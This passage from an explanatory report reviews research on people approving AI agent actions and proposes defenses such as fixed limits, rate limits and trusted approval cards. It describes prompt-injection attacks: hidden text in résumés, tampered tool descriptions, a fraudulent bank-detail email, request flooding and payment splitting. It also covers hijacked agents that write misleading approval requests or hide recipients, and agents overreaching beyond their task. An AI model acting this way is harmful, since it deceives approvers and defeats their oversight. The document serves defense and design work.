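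Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The study is more useful as evidence of how people decide which requests to check closely. In it, 63.6% of participants checked a request more carefully if it was unexpected, and 67.3% were less likely to grant one that didn't fit the task. Both are sensible ways to catch an agent's mistakes, but an attacker with a good pretext can make a harmful request seem expected and relevant to the task, as in the Tarnbeck case. When an agent requests permission to delete something, one interviewee asks why, which helps only if the agent has been neither hijacked nor deceived.

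### HAT-Lab: people working with a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a broader kind of deception, in which a compromised agent does the user's work and misleads the user about the result. They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with working email, documents and code, and recruited 303 people online. Each person completed three of nine tasks with an agent under attack. In a hiring task, for example, hidden text in a résumé led the agent to favor one candidate. In a medical task, hidden text led it to exaggerate a patient's depression score. In a travel task, a tampered tool description made it add $10 to a competitor's fare.

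After each task, a questionnaire asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. In the paper's two headline figures, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% also described the attack correctly. Both figures come from the condition with the weakest warning, a notice shown once at the start.

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but elsewhere they count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. The 8.6% is most likely a share of tasks. Each person had three chances to notice something, and some of them had stronger warnings. It is therefore probably too pessimistic to say that only 8.6% of people notice an attack.

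Neither figure measures how often people catch a harmful approval request. Participants weren't asked to permit a harmful action, and someone who noticed nothing odd might still have refused to send money. Every task contained an attack, so the study couldn't measure how often people would report something unusual about an honest agent. The harms also varied a lot, and in the cover-letter task the only planted sign was an odd spelling of "University", which a person could reasonably ignore.

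#### Why people missed the attacks

Li and colleagues identify six patterns in participants' failures. In *task-focused tunneling*, people concentrate so hard on finishing the job that they have no attention left for security. In *partial verification*, they check the first few results and trust the rest. *Utility override* means accepting a known risk because the agent saves so much work, and *algorithmic adherence* means treating good performance as evidence of safety. In *vigilance degradation*, people gradually become less cautious after good experiences. In *transparency preference*, they see a security warning as a sign of a well-run system and trust the system more.

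The paper argues that these patterns build on one another: people check a useful agent less, which leads them to trust it more and eventually defer to it completely. This is plausible, but the evidence for the sequence is participants' comments, and the team did not follow anyone over weeks or months. For payment approvals, partial verification may be the most worrying pattern. A manager who checks 50 of the agent's payments and finds them all correct learns that the agent usually matches invoices well, but almost nothing about how it responds when someone lies to it.

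Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems did not predict how often they did so. Those who began with high confidence noticed something wrong in 8.0% of cases, and the less confident in 8.9%. People who reported low trust in the agent during a task noticed problems more often than others (23.2% against 7.0%), and the paper treats this as evidence for a protective "security mindset". But participants rated their trust after finishing the task, and those who had seen something wrong would naturally report less trust.

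#### Did experts do worse?

The paper also reports an "expert's paradox", in which participants with advanced technical expertise did worse than everyone else. Under the weakest warning, the experts noticed something 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the others. They also did slightly worse under the two stronger warnings. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues think experts judge the quality of the agent's work and forget to question the process behind it.

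The differences between experts and non-experts are small and could be due to chance, since even the largest comparison included only 69 experts. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection. This may not be true of finance staff, because the study defined expertise mainly by technical background. An experienced accounts-payable manager may be better at spotting supplier fraud than a programmer is at spotting hidden text in a résumé.

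#### Which warnings helped

The three warnings were a notice at the start, a reminder beside every response from the agent, and an alert that interrupted the participant when the agent's output looked suspicious. The share who noticed something was 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. With the alert, 17.2% identified the attack correctly. Only 24% of people noticed the warning at the start.

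An interrupting alert helped much more when participants could easily check the problem. It raised the share who noticed from 6.3% to 40% in the cover-letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task, where checking took more work. The alert also depends on software first detecting a possible problem, and it would presumably help less if it often interrupted people for no reason. The paper doesn't report false alarms.

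These comparisons need some caution because the paper gives two sets of group sizes. The three groups have 101, 103 and 99 people in the description of the method, but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the stronger warnings, so a warning that an approver cannot act on may be worse than no warning.

A smaller experiment also found that people depend heavily on visible signs of a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed faults that passed the automatic checks, and stayed confident when they missed them. The Tarnbeck payment is a fault of the second kind, since the invoice matches and no check fails.

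### Experiments with many harmful requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports the experiment closest to a real approval from a hijacked agent. Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, and half the requests were harmful. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows where the file's contents came from.

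Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| Screen | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

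People caught more harmful requests when they saw more evidence, but they took longer and refused a few more harmless ones. With 20 people per screen, the difference in catch rate between the two screens with the most evidence could be zero. Those two screens also gave volunteers an explicit rule to compare the action with. The finance manager has no rule against paying Tarnbeck at a new account, and although she could see from a full log of the agent's steps that the account number came from an email, she couldn't see whether the email could be trusted.

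In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds decided whether to approve each action of a simulated agent. Their catch rate was similar, at 59.7%, but in this study the agent exceeded its task without any attacker.

#### The browser game

By far the largest set of decisions comes from a public browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of the game. The average player missed about a third of the threats.

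Miss rates varied widely by kind of threat. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 33.4% of commands that sent data out or ran untrusted code, and 35.0% of commands that read files outside the agent's task, such as stored credentials. The threat they missed most often ran a project script with a harmless-sounding name. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though a log just above the prompt showed the script's contents, including the part that sent data to an outside server. Across three such scripts, the miss rate was 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out.

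Players also refused many harmless commands. Clearing out old build files is routine, but 45% refused to let the agent do it, and 59% refused a change that pointed the agent to an internal software source. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while refusing at most one in five harmless commands. Some of the others who caught every threat had refused everything, and 7% of players approved every prompt.

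Wauters points out that about 34% of the commands were threats and that players knew the game was a test. For both reasons, the results can't provide a workplace catch rate. Besides causing the prevalence effect, rare threats change people's incentives. In the game, a player who catches 66% of threats and refuses 20% of harmless commands would be right in about 63% of refusals. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same player would be right in about one refusal in 300, and colleagues would soon complain about the mistaken ones. Most people would then refuse less often and miss more of the real threats.

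The game also froze for a few seconds after a mistake, so players learned of it immediately. An approver who lets through a fraudulent payment may not find out until the real supplier asks to be paid.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | People | Harmful share | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Failure type tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported | A yes won by volume, in part: many routine prompts, but no attacker sending them |
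| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 80 volunteers | 50% | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the screen | 8.3% to 14.2% | A truthful display, but without varying the reason |
| Yan | 34 people approving each action | 39% | 59.7% | 5.9% | A truthful display, but with no attacker and without varying the reason |
| Wauters | Players in over 40,000 runs | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure | A truthful display under time pressure, without varying the reason |
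| Li and colleagues | 303 online participants | Every task | None; 8.6% to 25.0% noticed something | Not measured | None directly; the agent's finished work was misleading |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 developers | Not applicable | None; self-reports | Not measured | None |
| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviewed, 115 surveyed | Not applicable | None; self-reports | Not measured | None |

Of the four studies that measured a catch rate, the one in which harmful requests were rare had by far the lowest. In the other three, at least a third of the requests were harmful, and people caught between 45% and 76% of them. The prevalence effect may explain much of this gap, but the studies also differ in their participants, screens and tasks, so we can't tell how much. For a company where harmful requests are rare, Anthropic's result is probably the better starting point.

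None of the approval experiments tests a reused approval or a display that misdescribes the action, and people would be unlikely to catch either.

### The central case is unmeasured

None of these studies measured how much the agent's false reason matters in the Tarnbeck case. To do that, an experiment would have to show different people the same action, accurately described, and change only the reason. Instead, Anthropic changed the command, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* changed the evidence on the screen, and Yan changed how the permission system worked.

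The innocent-looking scripts in the browser game come closest to testing how an agent's stated reason affects people's decisions. The agent gave an ordinary reason for running the script, the log displayed what the script would really do, and about half of the players' answers were wrong. But no players saw the same script with a different reason or none, so the result doesn't show how much the reason contributed to the errors, as opposed to the script's familiar name or the time limit.

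Designers of better approval screens also lack this evidence. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes an approval card for agents that use web pages, but leaves to future work a study of confirmation fatigue and how often people actually catch harmful requests.

The catch rate in the central case could be higher or lower than Anthropic found. It could be lower because Anthropic's testers missed commands that were visibly dangerous, and the Tarnbeck payment doesn't look dangerous. It could be higher because a finance manager who approves a few large payments a day has more time for each, is responsible for the money, and may have learned to distrust new bank details. A designer who needs a number for the chain of conditions should try a range of values.

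An attack's chance of success may depend less on the share of harmful requests people approve than one would expect. In the earlier example with a weak agent, the attack succeeded about 17% of the time if the manager approved 86% of harmful requests. It would succeed about 19% of the time at 95% approval and about 10% at 50%. An approver has to catch nine in ten harmful requests to cut the risk tenfold, and none of the approval experiments found an average catch rate that high, even when half of the requests were harmful.

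## Deciding which actions to ask about, and how often

Asking about more actions gives approvers more chances to catch a harmful one, but it may make them less attentive to each request. A designer therefore has to decide which actions need a person's judgment and find other ways to control the rest.

### Sorting actions into four groups

A company can sort everything its agent can do into four groups: actions the agent may always take, actions it may never take, even with approval, actions that an automated check decides, and actions that a person must approve. An action's group depends on how much harm it could do, whether the company can undo it, and whether text from outsiders could have influenced it.

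1. List the agent's actions by their effects, such as "delete a customer's record", and not by tool or command.
2. Forbid an action if it could do serious harm that the company can't undo and the agent can do its job without it.
3. Allow an action if it can do little harm, is easy to undo and has no effect outside the company.
4. Use an automated check if software can compare the action with a rule or record that the agent can't change.
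5. Send what remains to a person who knows, or can find out, whether the action is right.

If an outsider's text supplied a value that matters, such as an account number, neither a check nor a person should accept the value on the strength of that text alone. Here is how six actions might come out:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm | Influence of outside text | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
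| Save a draft reply to a supplier | Easily | Small | Likely, but nobody outside sees the draft | Allowed |
| Edit a file in a project under version control | Easily | Usually small | Possible | Allowed |
| Pay €900 to an account on the supplier's record | With difficulty | Small | The invoice supplies the amount | Automated check against the order and the day's total |
| Delete old records from a live customer database | With difficulty | Large | Possible | Person responsible for the database |
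| Change a supplier's bank details | Not once a payment has gone out | Large | An email often supplies the details | Forbidden |
| Send a password or access key outside the company | No | Large | Possible | Forbidden |

Under this scheme, the Tarnbeck request would never reach the finance manager in its original form. The agent can't change a supplier's bank details or pay an account that isn't on the supplier's record, so no approval will send €48,200 to account 7730. The agent can still report that an email gives new details. An employee confirms the change with the supplier and updates the record before the manager decides about the payment. Genuine changes take longer, but most suppliers rarely change banks.

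#### What the criteria involve

Listing effects is useful because different commands can do the same thing. A rule against one deletion command does little if the agent can delete the file in another way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, part of the cause was a filter that checked a command's text rather than its effect.

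The same study shows why reversibility matters. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described harm that was at least partly permanent, 29% described a recovery that took substantial effort, and 31% described an easy recovery. Some actions, such as leaking a password, are permanent by nature because the information can't be taken back from whoever has seen it.

Designers can also make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and asks during the task only about access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed in staging, where the user could still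 reject them. But reversibility helps only if someone notices the problem, and it can't retrieve data that has already left the company.

Software that decides when to ask for approval has to add up related actions. If it asks only about payments above a certain amount, several small payments can do as much damage as one large one without anyone being asked. In simulated trials by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting a payment succeeded every time when the system had no limit on totals, and never when it had one. By default, their system requires a new approval once a user's agents have taken five actions that change something, or spent $200, within ten minutes.

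Individually harmless steps can also add up to harm, as with the auditor who was supposed to receive only summary totals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes an automated check that records where each file's contents came from and compares the combined effect with the user's instructions. The check returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and its strictest setting blocks anything not marked "allowed". It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

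People will disagree about how to sort some actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions as three different reviewers. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 of them safe and the "pragmatic" one 87. Real colleagues could easily differ as much. A company should therefore write down its reasons for each group and include the person who will bear any loss in the sorting.

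#### Actions no approval can unlock

An attacker gains nothing by deceiving an approver about an action that nobody can approve. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, has a category of such actions called "hard denies". For example, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An attacker could still try to talk the user into that, but the user would have to act deliberately rather than just click on a routine prompt.

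Neither the agent nor the material it works on must be able to change the limits. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a setting in a project's files can't switch a session into auto mode or turn off permission checks. If it could, an attacker who could change the project could also loosen the rules for any agent that worked on it.

Forbidding too much also causes problems, because employees will look for a way around a restriction that blocks an action they need every day. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated prompts to rerun failed commands outside an isolated environment push users to switch the isolation off entirely. The list of forbidden actions should therefore be short and consist mostly of things the agent has no ordinary reason to do.

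### Why extra requests have a cost

Habituation means responding less to something because it keeps recurring without consequence. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests has learned that reading them changes nothing. Habituation may remain even after a night's sleep has relieved the person's tiredness.

Long before AI agents, research on computer warnings found evidence that repeated exposure to security dialogues can reduce attention to them, as Salerno and colleagues note. Wang and colleagues mention research in which users clicked through more than 90% of browser warnings about insecure connections. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work showing that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, and that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. This is a reason to make the few serious requests look different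 from the routine ones.

Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce prompts. Wang and colleagues object that each click widens the agent's access and nothing later narrows it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so software shouldn't treat them as permission for future actions.

Kodathala and colleagues found in simulations that the effect of a standing permission depended on how carefully the approver read requests. They tested an "allow similar" option against an attack that redirected a message to a new recipient. The option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero for a simulated approver who read the main fields, because the permission covered only the original recipient. But it raised the rate from 30% to 70% for one who sometimes approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered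 later uses.

#### A model of limited attention

Turan models the effect of extra requests mathematically. The probability that the reviewer judges a request correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th request, is 60% reliable at the 45th, and is only 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

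An automated guard gives each action *a* a risk score *s(a)* from 0 to 100, and asks the reviewer if the score is at or above a threshold θ. A dangerous action can get through because the guard doesn't ask or because the reviewer misses it:

share getting through = [number of dangerous actions with s(a) < θ + sum of (1 − r(ℓ)) over the dangerous actions sent to the reviewer] ÷ number of dangerous actions

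A lower threshold reduces the first term but increases ℓ, which makes the reviewer less reliable. Turan ran the model on the 125 coding actions:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

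The main result is that asking about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. As Turan says, this comes from a model, not a human study. The model assumes that attention declines, so unsurprisingly, too many requests do harm. The percentages shouldn't guide a real system either, because Turan had labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a far larger share than ordinary work would include.

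Turan's model also overestimates how well a fresh reviewer performs. Its reviewer never errs before reaching capacity, but the testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. On the other hand, the modeled reviewer never recovers, while a real one can take a break.

Kodathala and colleagues got a similar result from a different simulation that also assumed approver fatigue. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the system asked about nothing, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of that 31% (25 percentage points) came from actions the system allowed without asking. Fixed limits or an automated check on those actions would probably help more than trying to make the approver more attentive. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so the small difference between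 35% and 31% means little.

### How many refusals would be wrong

Even an approver far better than the browser-game players will mostly refuse harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that the approver has a catch rate of 90% and a false refusal rate of 5%:

right refusals = 10 × 0.90 = 9

wrong refusals = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Only about one refusal in 57 stops a harmful action. If each refusal leads to a ten-minute investigation, the company spends about 85 hours to stop nine such actions. This may be worthwhile for payments of €48,200, but not for purchases of €50.

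Sorting requests before they reach the approver can improve these numbers a great deal. If rules and automated checks settle 90% of the harmless requests, and all ten harmful ones still reach the approver, the approver has only about a thousand requests to read. They will correctly refuse nine and wrongly refuse about 50, so about one refusal in seven is right. In practice, the earlier checks will also let some harmful actions run without asking the approver, and the company has to count those against the improvement.

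A request is worth roughly the chance that the action is harmful, times the loss, times the catch rate. With the numbers above, asking about a €48,200 payment prevents about €43 of loss on average, while asking about a €50 purchase prevents less than five cents. If the catch rate is only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, asking about the large payment prevents only about €6.60. The company should compare that value with the approver's time, the cost of wrong refusals and the effect on attention to later requests.

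### Stopping repeated requests

An attacker who can make the agent ask again gets another chance each time. If the approver independently catches each attempt 98% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If the system locks the agent out after three refusals, the attacker gets at most three attempts, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%

Real attempts are not independent. An approver who has just refused a request may recognize it the second time, or give in to stop the requests, as in MFA fatigue. The lockout's effectiveness also depends heavily on the catch rate. The best screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* had a catch rate of 75.8%. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time.

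#### Rate limits, merged duplicates and lockouts

Kodathala and colleagues looked for such limits in existing software for building agents. They could measure this in seven products, and none capped the number of pending requests. In five of the seven, an agent could raise 20 requests in a single turn.

Their own system limits each session to six calls per minute and one pending request at a time, and each user to three pending requests across all sessions. If the agent repeats an identical request, the system merges the copies so that the approver sees only one. After three refusals, the system locks the agent out.

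Without these controls, flooding succeeded in every trial against an approver who read only the main fields. With them, it succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The controls limit the number of attempts but don't make the approver better at judging a request. The approvers were simulated, with error rates the researchers chose, so these figures don't estimate how often people would give in. They fit the arithmetic above, since an approver who misses one attempt in five would let through at least one of three about 49% of the time.

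Turan's model suggests that asking about fewer routine actions also makes flooding harder. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, the attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard asked about 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it asked about 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

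A lockout can also stop an honest agent. If the approver wrongly refuses 5% of requests, an honest agent that makes 60 requests in a session has a 58% chance of at least three refusals. A lockout after three total refusals is therefore practical only if the agent asks rarely. Counting only consecutive refusals would avoid most false lockouts, but it would make it harder to stop an agent that mixed harmful requests with routine ones.

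The count of refusals should also carry over between sessions. If the attacker can start again in ten new sessions, an approver who refuses 98% of malicious requests faces up to 30 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 45%. It is better to count refusals by the payee, the destination or the document that prompted the request. After a lockout, the agent should regain access only after someone has investigated.

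### When people write their own rules

Letting users decide in advance can also reduce prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned task, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond it.

Each participant used one of three systems. In the first, 34 people approved or refused each action. In the second, 44 people decided on only ten actions, including all seven that overreached, because an AI model had already allowed the other eight. In the third, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

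The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who reviewed every action and 54% for those who had the model's help. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between writing rules and reviewing every action remained statistically significant, but the difference between writing rules and having the model's help did not.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. When the agent then asked, they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so a person had explicitly approved about 90% of the overreaching actions that went through.

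An "ask" rule is less cautious than it looks, because it postpones the decision to a moment when the user is trying to get something done. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted the agent to handle some example actions. Under "ask" rules, the agent then requested approval 56 times for an action that the same participant had said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of those requests.

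It isn't clear why the people with rules approved so much. Some may have assumed that a request that got past their rules was probably fine. People who had chosen "never" didn't see the requests that rule covered, so those who did see them may have been more permissive. But this second explanation can't account for the whole group blocking less overreach, because that total includes the automatic blocks.

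The experiment also gives reason for caution about the capacity model. Both of the other systems cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 10 or 11, but neither group of approvers blocked more overreach. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter, but designers still shouldn't assume that approvers will use the time they save to read the remaining requests more carefully.

Broad categories were part of the problem, since "never spend money" would also have stopped the ride to the airport that the user wanted. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one known recipient but asking about new ones. Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. For private information, however, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and none of the necessary actions, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. In a company, it makes more sense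 for whoever is responsible for the data or money to set such limits for everyone.

### The dispute over automated approval

Anthropic wants a classifier to take over most routine approvals from people. It introduced auto mode for this purpose in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and has since made it the default for more and more users. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* reports that recent versions start in auto mode on every plan.

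The main evidence is the study of 1,053 testers, in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users weren't assigned to a mode at random, other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap.

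Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false refusal rate, which the tester study did not. The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick decision and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the second stage cut the false refusal rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more harmful actions through.

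How many it misses depends on the test:

| Test by Anthropic or its contractors | Harmful actions the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7%, down from 12% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent went too far | 17% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

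In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope or risk unclear. They found a miss rate of 81%, partly because edits to files inside the project never reached the classifier. The tasks were chosen to be hard, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary work, but it shows that a check can't catch actions that an earlier rule has already allowed. The same would apply to the file edits in the table of six actions, and a company should review such changes before using them in a live system.

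#### The case for fixed limits

Wang and colleagues object that a language model guarding another may share its weaknesses, so an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the guard. A rule that an agent may read only one folder doesn't have this problem, because software can apply it the same way every time, however persuasive the agent is. Wang and colleagues also argue that a model can't know things the user never told it. In their April 2026 survey, they supported this by noting that no production system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic's change of default has since weakened that part of the argument.

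Anthropic has partly answered the first objection through the classifier's design. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, so a false reason in an approval request can't influence its decision. However, it often can't determine where a value came from. In the Tarnbeck case, it would receive an instruction to pay suppliers and a payment to a supplier, but not the email the account number came from.

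Simon Willison, a software developer, responded on his blog the day after Anthropic announced the new default. He accepted that constant approvals lead to fatigue and that auto mode is the better solution, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that looked like a routine part of the work. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

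Fixed limits have their own weaknesses. Someone has to think of them in advance, and Wang and colleagues cite an automatic rule generator that missed about 29% of the necessary rules. Rules in plain language offer little protection if the agent itself has to interpret and obey them. Strict limits also prevent some useful work.

Anthropic has the stronger argument for routine actions, because a classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions still does much better than its testers. But even a 7% miss rate is too high for an action that could ruin a company, particularly if an attacker can try repeatedly. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" there. That advice only works if these reviews are rare enough for people to do them carefully.

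A classifier can assess actions that nobody thought to write a rule about, but a fixed limit still holds when the same false story has misled the classifier, the agent and the approver. The fixed limit is the relevant protection for the payment to account 7730.

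## Showing the approver the real action

When an action needs a person's approval, the approver can judge only what is on the screen. If the agent wrote everything there, the approver is judging the agent's description of the action, and a hijacked agent can write whatever description is most likely to be approved.

In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker has hijacked the agent, so it adds an outside address as a hidden recipient but mentions only the boss in its approval request. Everything in the request is true, and rereading it wouldn't reveal the problem, because the one suspicious fact is missing. The team tested 15 AI models as approvers, and all 15 approved this request but refused when they saw both recipients.

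Researchers have shown that attackers can make the approval screens of real agent products mislead approvers. Weng (2026) notes in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that the vendors who received one such report considered the problem outside their threat models.

### The Bybit theft

In the most expensive known case of a misleading approval screen, which did not involve AI agents, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025. Bybit's own staff had approved the transaction that made the theft possible. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

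Bybit held the money in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline. At least three people had to sign each transaction, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. On the day of the attack, the signers were making a scheduled transfer to an internet-connected wallet. Bybit said in a statement reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Bybit Incident Update* (2025) that the attack "masked the signing interface". The company added in a post quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025) that the screen displayed the correct address while the attack changed the underlying logic. The signers thought they were moving money between two of the company's wallets, but they were giving the attackers control of one of them.

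Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. In his account, which CertiK's *Bybit incident technical analysis* summarizes, all the signers saw the correct address and transaction data on the wallet provider's genuine website. But the site's contents had been altered. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, an interim report by the security firm Sygnia found that the attackers had apparently compromised a developer's computer at Safe, the wallet provider, and used it to insert a script aimed at Bybit. DL News reports that a second security firm reached the same conclusions.

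The three signatures were not independent checks, because all the signers relied on the same screen. The signatures did work, since the system carried out the transaction that people had signed. The signers could also have checked the transaction on their hardware devices, which store the signing keys, but an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that they approved it without verifying the full details there. A second display helps only if people read and understand it.

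### What you see is what you sign

Designers of electronic signatures had a remedy before AI agents existed. Their principle, "what you see is what you sign", requires the document on the screen to match the one that the signature covers. Weng explains that banks and makers of hardware wallets apply it by sending the transaction details straight from a secure component to a trusted display, bypassing the ordinary software that an attacker could alter.

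European payment law has a similar rule, called dynamic linking, in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 European Commission regulation. When the rule applies, the payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. The provider must also protect the information displayed to the payer from tampering.

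The rule also covers batches, which matter for an agent that pays many suppliers at once. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* explains that the provider should link the code to every payee in the batch and the payer should be able to check the list. A finance manager who approves "42 invoices, €310,000 in total" should likewise be able to open the list, and the approval should fail if the agent swaps a single payee.

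For most other agent actions, approvers need to see more than the amount and payee. An email, for example, can do harm through its text or an extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues tested a screen that showed only the amount and payee. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time against a simulated approver who read the main fields, compared with 6% when the screen showed the whole action.

Weng adapted these ideas to agents in June 2026 under the name Consent Integrity. It has four conditions:

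1. **Truthful rendering.** Trusted software produces the display from the action itself, and doesn't rely on the agent's description.
2. **Faithfulness.** The display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords, and whether it destroys anything permanently. This applies even if the agent has disguised the action.
3. **Trusted path.** The agent can't draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer it.
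4. **Binding to execution.** The approval permits only the action that the approver saw.

Showing the real action is harder for agents than for signatures, partly because the agent normally writes the display and may be the attacker. Also, a payment order is easy to read, but a computer command may mean little to the approver until software has worked out what it does. Weng accepts that no software can do this for every command, and proposes the weaker goal of labeling an action as uninspectable when software can't classify it, and never presenting that action as safe.

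### How a trusted card works

A trusted card is an approval screen that meets the first three conditions, and binding meets the fourth. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that combines the two.

1. **Intercept the action.** The agent has no direct access to the payment system. It sends its tool call to the gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't alter. If the agent has another way to make payments, the remaining steps are useless.
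2. **Put it in a standard form.** The gateway rewrites the call so that equivalent calls look the same, for example by using complete file paths and lower-case email addresses. It refuses any field it doesn't recognize and leaves out the agent's explanation. It then computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any value changes.
3. **Render the card.** The gateway produces the card from the standard form. It lists every recipient in the title, warns about new ones and makes invisible characters visible. Different actions always produce different cards. If the agent's explanation appears at all, it is in a closed box with the label "untrusted".
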